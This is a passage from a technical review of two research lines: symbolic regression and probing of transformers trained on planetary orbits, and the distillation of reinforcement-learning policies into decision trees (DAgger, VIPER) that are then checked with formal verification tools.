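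Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the law without these built-in assumptions. The network had to explain the motion through equal and opposite forces between pairs of bodies, so the existence of such forces was assumed. The way the force depends on distance and on the two masses is a finding, because the edge function could have represented almost any other dependence.

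*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports a related result for the ephemerides of 308 asteroids. The procedure recovered Kepler's rule that an orbiting body sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It also recovered the inverse-square law, which was again selected on 31 held-out asteroids. The final expression for the energy was assembled from separately recovered pieces rather than found as a single formula.

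### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues studied what a network learns without such help. They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer predicts the next token (a symbol from a fixed vocabulary) in a sequence and can use all the earlier tokens within its context. Theirs had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated sequences, 20 billion tokens in total.

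Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets, either every week or every six months. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. To turn positions into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A bin is about 0.014 AU wide, so the Earth's orbit is about 140 bins across.

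The transformer performed very well by the usual standard of machine learning, with an R² above 0.9999 on unseen solar systems. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last position, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

### The inductive bias probe

Kepler could also predict orbits, using the rule that planets move in ellipses, long before Newton explained them with a force. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for a test that distinguishes having a world model from merely being able to predict. A world model is a model of a domain's state and how that state changes. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

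Their test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a trained network, which means training it further on a new task. Many functions fit any small data set, so the network has to fill the gaps in some way. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should fill them with functions of the Newtonian state.

1. Create 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples. In each data set, the output is a different linear function of the state.
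2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer on each data set.
3. Run all the copies on the same new inputs. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart a copy's two outputs are, and average over the copies.
4. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input.
5. Compare the two. If the transformer relies on the state, inputs that are close together for the oracle should also be close together for the transformer.

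The probe checks only whether the outputs depend on the state, not whether they are correct, because many functions fit each small data set. The transformer did badly. Its copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a version of the probe on the board game Othello and found a plausible reason why a network can predict accurately with an incomplete representation of the state. They took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to output the full board. Even when that board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the true board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, so training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them.

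The Othello results are also a reason for caution about the probe, because the network with the lower probe scores did better on a new task that depends on the board. One of the probe's scores measures whether inputs with the same state get the same output, and another measures whether inputs with different states get different outputs, with 1 being perfect. The pretrained transformer scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one with no pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843. But when both were trained to predict which player has more tiles, the pretrained one reached an accuracy of 95.6% and the other 75.4%. Pretraining had clearly taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report a correlation between probe scores and performance on new tasks, but this pair of networks does not fit that pattern.

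### Five laws from one network

In the experiment closest to symbolic distillation, Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the transformer on orbits from our solar system, giving it the correct force vectors for 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the remaining observations were poor, and many of the vectors did not point towards the Sun.

They next fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, training on 9,000 simulated systems plus two labelled time steps from each of 1,000 test systems. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions each from the test systems, then used PySR to search for a formula that gives the predicted force from the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the true distance r. Up to a constant factor, PySR returned the following.

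| Sample | Extracted law |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The correct law is m₁m₂/r². Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses. If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's mass, it never exceeds 0.001 in these data, so the second formula is nearly constant.

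The search settings did not cause the failure to recover Newton's law. PySR could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials in expressions of up to 20 nodes, and the law needs only eight. Vafa and colleagues also ran the same search on an oracle that predicts each force from the two training examples with the most similar true states, and it returned the correct law for all five samples.

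All five samples come from the same fine-tuned network, which is a single function. If a short formula described this function well, PySR should have found roughly the same one each time, as it did for the oracle. The five different formulas suggest that no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits the network's predictions, and that PySR picked up whatever pattern stood out in each sample. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample is therefore too strong. They list the formulas without their errors, so how well each one fits the predictions is unknown.

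The comparison with the oracle is also not quite fair, because the oracle received the planet's mass while the transformer received only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, which is the same difficulty that Lemos and colleagues had with light bodies. The transformer could therefore infer a test planet's mass only from the two labelled time steps.

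Two further results show that missing masses can't be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their orbits carry information about the masses. PySR's formula for that network, m₁/e^r, was still wrong. The fine-tuned network also got the direction of the force wrong, although the direction depends only on the bodies' positions.

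They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full trajectory of a planet and ten values of the force, without mentioning that these were forces. The models' estimates for the other time steps were mostly poor, and PySR again found incorrect laws. The test was small, with only five solar systems and no fine-tuning, and it gives little evidence about later models.

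### What a formula fitted after fine-tuning can show

PySR fitted its formulas to the fine-tuned network, but the conclusion is meant to apply to the network before fine-tuning. The most important disagreement about the study is probably whether this inference is legitimate.

One argument for the test is that fine-tuning supplied very few labels in the solar system experiment, so the network had to fill most of the gaps with what it had learned in pretraining. If pretraining had already produced an internal variable for the force, fine-tuning would only have needed to connect it to the output. The poor results indicate that no such variable was easily accessible. This is the right test for people who want to build on pretrained networks in science, because they will adapt them this way. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that there seems to be a long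 way to go even for basic mechanics.

But fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps and changed the network's weights. It may have destroyed an existing representation of the force or found a shortcut that bypassed it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues more generally that invasive adaptation corrupts the physics in a network's internal states. Correct forces after fine-tuning would also have been ambiguous evidence, because the network could have learned them from the labels.

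A formula fitted after fine-tuning is therefore direct evidence only about the fine-tuned network. The experiments by Vafa and colleagues show that pretraining did little to prepare the transformer to predict forces, but they do not rule out that the pretrained transformer represented force. Lemos and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their formula to part of the original network, with its weights unchanged.

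### Tokens that scramble space

Liu and colleagues examined the network with linear probes, without retraining it. A linear probe tests how well a weighted sum of the network's activations reproduces a known quantity, as measured by R².

Liu and colleagues first examined how the transformer represents tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Two neighbouring bins on the x axis therefore start out as unrelated as two bins at opposite ends, and the network has to learn from data that they are close together. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues mapped a circular orbit through these embeddings, it came out as four blurred clouds. The rough order of the quadrants survived, but the order of points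 within each quadrant was mostly lost.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them. This explanation of the failure is plausible but incomplete. They probed only the embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, and later layers may hold a better map. They also concede that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form. The transformer must represent position well somewhere, or it could not have predicted the next bin so accurately.

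To find out when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which need only one coordinate. The shortfall of the map followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Longer embeddings hardly helped beyond a length of about eight. With 7,000 bins, adding data brought smaller and smaller gains, while reducing the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically. Fewer bins also mean coarser predictions, so there is a limit to this remedy.

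### Continuous inputs and noisy contexts

The other remedy is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors in continuous predictions accumulate in a rollout until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Bins limit this accumulation because they force each prediction back onto a fixed set of values.

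Liu and colleagues solved it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue an orbit from slightly wrong data. They tested this on simulated planets around a fixed sun, giving the network 50 positions and having it generate the next 50. A moderate amount of noise worked best. When the noise and the number of bins were each tuned, continuous coordinates gave lower errors than bins for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which matches what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

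Better predictions still did not lead the network to Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten its context.

### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

Newton's law determines a planet's next position from very little information. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions can take the straight-line part directly from its input, but it has to compute the acceleration. A network that receives 100 positions can instead determine which ellipse the planet is moving on and predict the next position along it, without computing any force.

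Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and probed every layer for Newtonian and Keplerian quantities. The Newtonian quantities were the strength of the force and its x and y components. The Keplerian quantities were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points to the planet's closest approach to the sun and indicates how elongated the orbit is. The table gives the approximate R² in the layer where each quantity was easiest to read.

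| Context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew from the shorter of these lengths to the longer, the network steadily represented the ellipse more clearly and the force less clearly.

The network with the long context also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. So a researcher who selects networks by prediction error will tend to discard the one that represents the force. This helps explain how a transformer with an R² above 0.9999 could do so badly on a test for Newtonian mechanics, since its context was ten times as long as the longest that Liu and colleagues compared.

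Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about the earlier failure. Liu and colleagues kept the sun's mass the same for all orbits, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it. With a fixed solar mass, the force per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's position, so the network never has to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues also used a single time step, which they mention as a simplification. That step covers about a tenth of a revolution for the smallest orbits, where the short-step approximation is rough.

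An R² of 0.9 is still high. Both networks contain a good deal of information about both descriptions, so calling one purely Newtonian and the other purely Keplerian would be misleading. The results from Liu and colleagues also rest only on probes, and a probe can detect a quantity that the network never uses. Showing that a network computes positions from forces would require changing the represented force and checking whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

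They also did not extract a formula. They point out that a probe requires researchers to know in advance what to look for, and they suggest symbolic regression on the internal states as a next step. Whether PySR would find Newton's law in the short-context network has not been tested, but an R² of 0.999 makes that network a promising place to look.

### Better forecasts without better forces

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the long context and the same 7,000 bins as Vafa and colleagues. Their transformers were about the same size as the one by Vafa and colleagues but were trained on only 100,000 orbits. One version predicted how a planet moves relative to its star instead of its absolute position. Another added a small component that computes a proposed movement from the distances and relative motions of the bodies, much like the edge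 function of a graph network.

This component reduced the squared error of the relative version's forecasts from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². Christou and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a linear probe to read the acceleration from their internal states. The added component did not make the acceleration easier to read. On a scale where 1 is the error of assuming no acceleration, the probe's error was 0.987 for the relative version and 0.988 for the version with the component.

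These probes did not change the weights, so damage from fine-tuning cannot explain their failure. But the probes were linear, so they could have missed an acceleration that was encoded nonlinearly.

Fine-tuning on forces gave somewhat better results. Christou and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when their directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average over 16 combinations of planet and time step was 0.337 for the basic transformer. It rose to 0.544 when they combined relative positions with a training objective that ties changes in the network's internal state to the planet's movement. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and the comparison uses a single training run.

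Even moderate scores of this kind can mislead. On one orbit, a network trained with force labels achieved a cosine of 0.373, but replacing all its predictions with their average, a constant vector, gave 0.388.

Networks can also predict other physical data accurately without an underlying law. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) examined pretrained networks that fill in missing values in tables. The networks interpolated physical data well but showed no sign of using physical dimensions, which constrain both sides of an equation to have the same units. Every physical law satisfies this constraint, so a network that relied on laws should benefit from it.

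### When a search for a formula fails

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, whether or not it is correct. The same program, using the same kind of score, produced both Newton's law and cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and a reader who did not know the right answer would have no obvious reason to trust one more than the other. The formula can describe the network accurately only if the network, or the part under study, computes something close to a short formula in the variables available to the search.

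The orbit studies suggest three checks for this. The first is to run the search on a model that receives the true state, as Vafa and colleagues did. This shows whether the operators and the amount of data are sufficient, but it is possible only where the state is known. The second is to repeat the search on several samples from the same network, which takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the answer. If the formulas disagree as much as those five did, none of them is a law that the network follows. The third is to measure the formula's fidelity to the network on new inputs. Low fidelity would have ruled out the meaningless laws without any reference to Newton.

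If a search fails these checks, the network may still contain a compact law in other variables. The transformer with the long context is a likely example. A search for a force law might fail on its predictions even if an equally short formula for an ellipse fits them well. That formula would be correct for a single planet around a heavy sun but fail for three bodies of similar mass, whose paths are not ellipses. Newton's law covers both cases. Lemos and colleagues could look for it directly because they had built their network so that the interaction between two bodies had to act as a force.

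## Decision trees extracted from game-playing and control policies

When Lemos and colleagues used their network to predict a whole year of orbits, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets drifted off course. This problem is worse for extracted policies, because a policy's actions change what the agent observes next. One wrong action can lead to a situation where the agent makes more mistakes. Most work on extracting decision trees from policies tries to address this problem.

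### Why copying recorded actions fails

The obvious way to extract a tree is behaviour cloning, which means running the teacher network, recording each state and the action taken there, and fitting a tree to the record. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this can fail because the record contains only states that the teacher reached. For example, a good driver rarely gets close to the edge of the road, so a record of good driving contains little about how to steer back from it.

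A simple calculation shows how costly this can be. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the student picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. After the first wrong action it is lost, and it pays a cost of 1 for that step and every later one. A mistake at the first step then costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is roughly

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

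With ε = 0.001, the cost is about 5 for an episode of 100 steps and about 19 for one of 200 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If the student could recover immediately after each mistake, the costs would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The general result has the same form. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the student's total loss over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

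Ross and colleagues also observed the failure in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they trained a simple linear controller to imitate a human player on a track that floats in space. Recording more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The student often got stuck right against an obstacle because the training data contained no example of getting past one from that position.

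The quadratic growth is a worst case, and on some tasks mistakes do less harm. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested behaviour cloning on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Trees with at most 31 nodes achieved an average reward of 190 out of 200.

### DAgger: labels for the states the student reaches

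DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It collects training data where the student actually goes.

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, fit a new student to the whole collection, and return to step 2.
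5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that performs best in validation.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best available student on all the collected states and u is the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound on lost reward grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong action can lose all the later reward, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than T²ε.

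After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the racing track. In the Mario game, the student learned to free itself from obstacles because its training data included the positions where it had been stuck.

DAgger suits extraction particularly well because a teacher network can label new states on demand, as in TREPAN, whereas a human teacher would have to say how they would steer out of situations they didn't get into themselves. But the network may have seen few such situations in training, so its labels for them may be poor.

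### How VIPER weights the states

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) found that DAgger produces much larger trees than necessary because it treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, also uses the teacher's estimate of how much each action matters.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, and many such methods also learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the teacher from then on. V(s) is the same quantity when the agent takes the teacher's own action. VIPER gives each state the weight

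w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum runs over all actions. If the teacher takes the best available action, the weight is the gap between the best and the worst action. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the teacher for a number of episodes, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Compute the weight of each recorded state from the teacher's Q-function.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data collected so far, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
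4. Fit a decision tree to this set with CART, a standard tree-learning program.
5. Run the new tree, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, add them to the data, and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, return the tree that performed best.

If the teacher has no Q-function but outputs a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead.

An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. A car can steer left or right and is either on an open road or at the edge of a cliff.

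| State | Q(left) | Q(right) | Weight | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10 | 9 | 1 | 80 |
| Cliff edge | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The teacher steers left on the open road and right at the cliff. Suppose the tree may have only one leaf, so it must output the same action in both states. Without weights, CART picks left, which matches the teacher on 80 of the 100 visits but loses 10 on each of the 20 visits to the cliff, for a total loss of 200. With weights, the open road has a total weight of 80 × 1 = 80 and the cliff 20 × 10 = 200, so about 71% of the resampled data come from the cliff and CART picks right. Steering right loses 1 on each visit to the open road, for a total loss of 80.

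Assuming the number of visits is fixed, the weighted tree loses less than half as much reward as the other tree, but its fidelity to the teacher is only 20%, compared with 80%. A tree with one test and two leaves would get both states right, so the weights matter only when the tree is too small to copy the teacher in every state. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, where a policy that disagrees with the teacher at one step per episode earns nothing, while another that disagrees at almost every step earns nearly the full reward.

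The weight is a crude measure when there are more than two actions. If the car at the cliff could also brake, with a Q of 9.9, braking instead of steering right would lower Q by only 0.1, but VIPER would penalise it as heavily as driving off the cliff. Li and colleagues therefore changed the tree-learning program itself so that it accounts for the loss in Q from every action when choosing a test.

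Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for VIPER without the factor u, although the weights bring a similar factor back into the error term. The proof also requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. For trees, VIPER is a heuristic that has to be tested by experiment.

### Tree sizes and rewards

The main test was Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, where the reward is the difference in points, at most 21. The teacher played from the screen images, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed and the paddle's position. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached a given reward.

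| Reward | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are smaller throughout, by a factor of 10 for a perfect score of 21 and a factor of 27 for a score of 20. Going from 20 to 21 takes six times as many nodes. Smaller trees are possible, since Li and colleagues reached 21 points in Pong with the tree size limited to 80.

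Other tasks need far smaller or far larger trees. A tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) reached the full reward of 200 on a version of cart-pole where the cart must also move right. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a tree with 9,757 nodes reached a reward of 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189.

Li and colleagues also tested how much VIPER depends on collecting states from the student. With data from the teacher alone, VIPER scored −7.6 in Pong. Their own method, also using only teacher data, reached 21 because it used the cost of every action. So recorded play can be enough for extraction if it includes the costs of the actions not taken, which a record of actions alone lacks.

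### What the solver found in toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees mainly because trees are easy to verify. Verifying a policy means proving that it has some property in every possible situation, including those that never came up in testing.

They could not do this for Atari Pong because they had no exact description of how the game behaves, so they built a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the game ends when the ball gets past the paddle. Their tree for this version had 31 nodes and, like its teacher, got a perfect score over 50 test games.

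Between bounces, the ball moves in a straight line, and each path through the tree is a list of simple inequalities, so one long logical formula can describe everything that can happen in the next 40 time steps. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within that time, the same argument applies to the next round and the paddle never misses. Bastani and colleagues ran Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, on the formula to search for a starting position that leads to a loss.

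Z3 found a losing position in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues looked at the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top that selects a safer action in this case. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. For both fixes, Z3 then proved that no losing position remained, provided the ball has a certain minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

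The tree had passed every test game, so testing alone had missed the fault. The original network did not lose from that position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. A proof or counterexample for the tree is therefore not the same kind of evidence about the network. Bastani and colleagues note that the network may have other faults, which they had no way of finding.

### Approximations in the cart-pole proofs

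For the version of cart-pole in which the cart moves to the right, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole never tilts too far, but only for the first ten time steps. The proof also assumes that the pole starts nearly upright and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole return to rest after a small disturbance. They found that neither the network nor the tree was stable, although both had perfect rewards, because the reward only requires the pole not to fall. They got a stable tree by replacing the network with a conventional controller, computed from the equations of motion, as the teacher. The result is therefore little evidence about extraction from neural networks. The tree had three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf. The proof again used an approximation of the physics, though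 a closer one.

For Atari Pong, the only property checked was that small changes in the input leave the tree's action unchanged. This took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network trained on the same seven inputs, the same check with Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished for the fifth after an hour.

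### High rewards with low fidelity

A tree meant to help people understand its teacher must match the teacher's behaviour as well as earn a high reward. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue that VIPER favours reward over fidelity. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the tree's action probabilities differ from the teacher's. In one of their tests, a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II with three soldiers on each side, their trees agreed with the teacher 89.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for VIPER's, and won more often.

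In a battle of eight against eight, none of the trees did well.

| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree with fidelity penalty | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Support vector machine with fidelity penalty | 76.9% | 78.8% |

A support vector machine, a classifier that is harder to read than a tree, agreed with the teacher about as often as VIPER's tree did but won more than a hundred times as many battles. Average agreement is therefore a poor guide to performance, presumably because a few disagreements at critical moments decide a battle. Liu and colleagues suggest that VIPER won so few battles because its weighting discards many examples of rare situations. This is plausible, but the comparison comes from the designers of a rival method.

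Li and colleagues raise a related objection to DAgger and VIPER. Early students perform badly and reach states that the teacher never visits. These states stay in the training data and shape the final tree, so some of its branches may describe what the teacher would do in situations it never encounters. In Pong, VIPER's tree also visited states much further from the teacher's than Li and colleagues' tree did (a statistical distance of 0.34 against 0.09).

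### Readability measured by time and memory

Researchers usually measure a tree's readability by its size, but this doesn't allow comparisons with other kinds of policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures intended to allow them. The time a computer takes to compute one action stands in for how hard it is to work out an action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for how hard it is to read the whole policy.

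Such measurements depend heavily on how the software is written. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison spelled out. Without this step, policies of very different sizes gave almost the same measurements.

They extracted about 40,000 policies from existing networks for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The students were linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums of several inputs (oblique trees), and very small neural networks. The main findings were:

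- Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the control tasks and the robots. On the Atari games, where they didn't try behaviour cloning, DAgger with VIPER's weights did best.
- The students almost always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on robots and Atari games.
- Trees were quicker to compute than small networks, but a network could take up less memory than a tree with a similar number of parameters.
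- No kind of policy was best everywhere. A small network offered the best compromise between reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong.
- Some readable policies solved Pong, which they described with 20 numbers. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game that took 180 numbers.

The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute. This fits the difference between Pong and Seaquest, although Seaquest also has three times as many actions.

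Processor time and bytes are doubtful measures of human effort. Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. But only one of the two measures consistently favours trees, and no people took part in the new study. A tree that tests "height above the ground" would also get about the same score as one that tests an unnamed sensor value.

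### Trees with up to 1,024 leaves

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) gives more recent figures for how much reward is lost. Ringer and Tokic extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves from networks for ten control tasks. The table lists some of the average rewards, with the spread between episodes.

| Task | Teacher network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
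| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |

Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated bodies that have to move forward. The trees for HalfCheetah and Walker2d lost 44% and 54% of the reward, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the limit on leaves. VIPER's half-cheetah tree, with nearly five times as many nodes, lost only 4%. But VIPER's teacher was much weaker, and the newer tree earned more reward in absolute terms, so a better teacher may be harder to copy. The large spread for Walker2d probably means the body walks well in some episodes and falls early in others.

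In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree scored 84 points more than its teacher network. It also passed 200, the usual threshold for solving the task, which the teacher did not reach. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler policy generalised better. But to score so much higher, the tree must act differently from the network in situations that affect the score, so it is a questionable guide to the network's behaviour.

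Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, and removes the least-visited nodes, restoring them if the average reward falls too far. On cart-pole, this left a tree with six leaves that performed as well as the original. Most of the original tree was unnecessary, so the size of an extracted tree can greatly overstate how complicated the policy is.

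In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, reward did not fall as steadily with tree size. The average reward was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. The spread was around 90 to 150 points, so it is hard to say whether the 32-leaf tree was better than the 126-leaf tree.

Removing rarely used nodes is risky where safety matters, because a branch for emergencies is rarely used. The check on average reward protects such a branch only if an emergency occurs during the test runs and lowers the reward enough to show up in the average. VIPER's weights, by contrast, give rare but critical states more influence on the tree.

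### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applied extraction and verification to teams of three to seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, look for three fixed targets, and send each other one of 128 possible messages. Farooq and Iqbal extracted one tree per drone from the networks. For teams of five, fidelity depended on the permitted depth, the largest number of tests allowed between the top of the tree and a leaf.

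| Depth | Fidelity | Internal nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not given |
| 12 | 95.4% | not given |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

The last 2,400 nodes raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees of depth 15 into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state. They checked 18 requirements, and the trees met 16, including all five that concern safety. For example, the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees captured all three targets within 200 steps only 43.8% of the time, instead of the required 50%, and did not divide up the work as clearly as required.

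At a fidelity of 97.9%, the tree and the network disagree about four times per drone over 200 steps. In the worst case, any one of these disagreements could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal therefore bound the network's collision probability by the tree's collision probability plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. This gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

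They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. For the three safety requirements they compared, the trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the networks are safe under the simulated conditions, but it comes from testing the networks, which they could have done without any trees.

The figures for the trees are not strict guarantees either. PRISM could not handle the whole team at once, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated the collision probability for each pair of drones, using estimates of how the others behave, and added the results. They estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, so the errors for the 21 pairs in a team of seven could total 1.68 points. Farooq and Iqbal write that the collision probability would still be well below the 1% limit, but adding 1.68 points to their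 estimate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%. With five drones, which form ten pairs, it could reach 1.1%, slightly over the limit.

### Readable trees and machine-checkable trees

Whether a person can read a tree with 1,800 internal nodes depends on what they want to know. To find out why a drone turned left at a particular moment, they follow a single path of at most 15 tests, which takes a minute or two. This is an advantage over a neural network, where every action involves all the weights.

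To find out whether the drone ever turns towards a neighbour that is too close, a person would have to go through all 1,801 leaves. At one minute per leaf, this would take 30 hours, and they would also have to remember how the leaves fit together. A solver can do this check instead, so trees of this size are machine-checkable but not readable as a whole. Farooq and Iqbal more or less concede this when they call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and recommend that human auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 nodes around the leaves where collisions are likely. Auditors can read these extracts, but will find in them only the dangers that somebody already suspected.

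Machine checking is limited too, because a solver checks only the properties people specify, and most of the interesting ones require an exact model of the environment, which was missing even for Atari Pong. Someone who reads a whole policy might notice a fault that nobody had thought to check for. The two methods worked well together on toy Pong, where the solver found the losing position and people could see what was wrong and repair it because the tree had only 31 nodes.

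Nobody has established how large a tree can be before people can no longer follow it. None of these studies gave its trees to human readers, which Ringer and Tokic list among the limitations of their work. The cart-pole tree with six leaves is surely readable. The Pong tree with 769 nodes probably isn't, and neither are the trees that come close to matching the networks on simulated robots. On the present evidence, people can read the trees only for easy tasks, though software can still check those for harder tasks.

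### Why images are hard for trees

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold. If the ball's height is an input, a single test determines whether the ball is in the upper half of the screen. If the input is an image instead, each pixel shows only whether the ball is at that spot, so the tree would have to test pixel after pixel to find the ball, with a separate branch for each possible position. To find the ball's speed, it would also have to compare several images.

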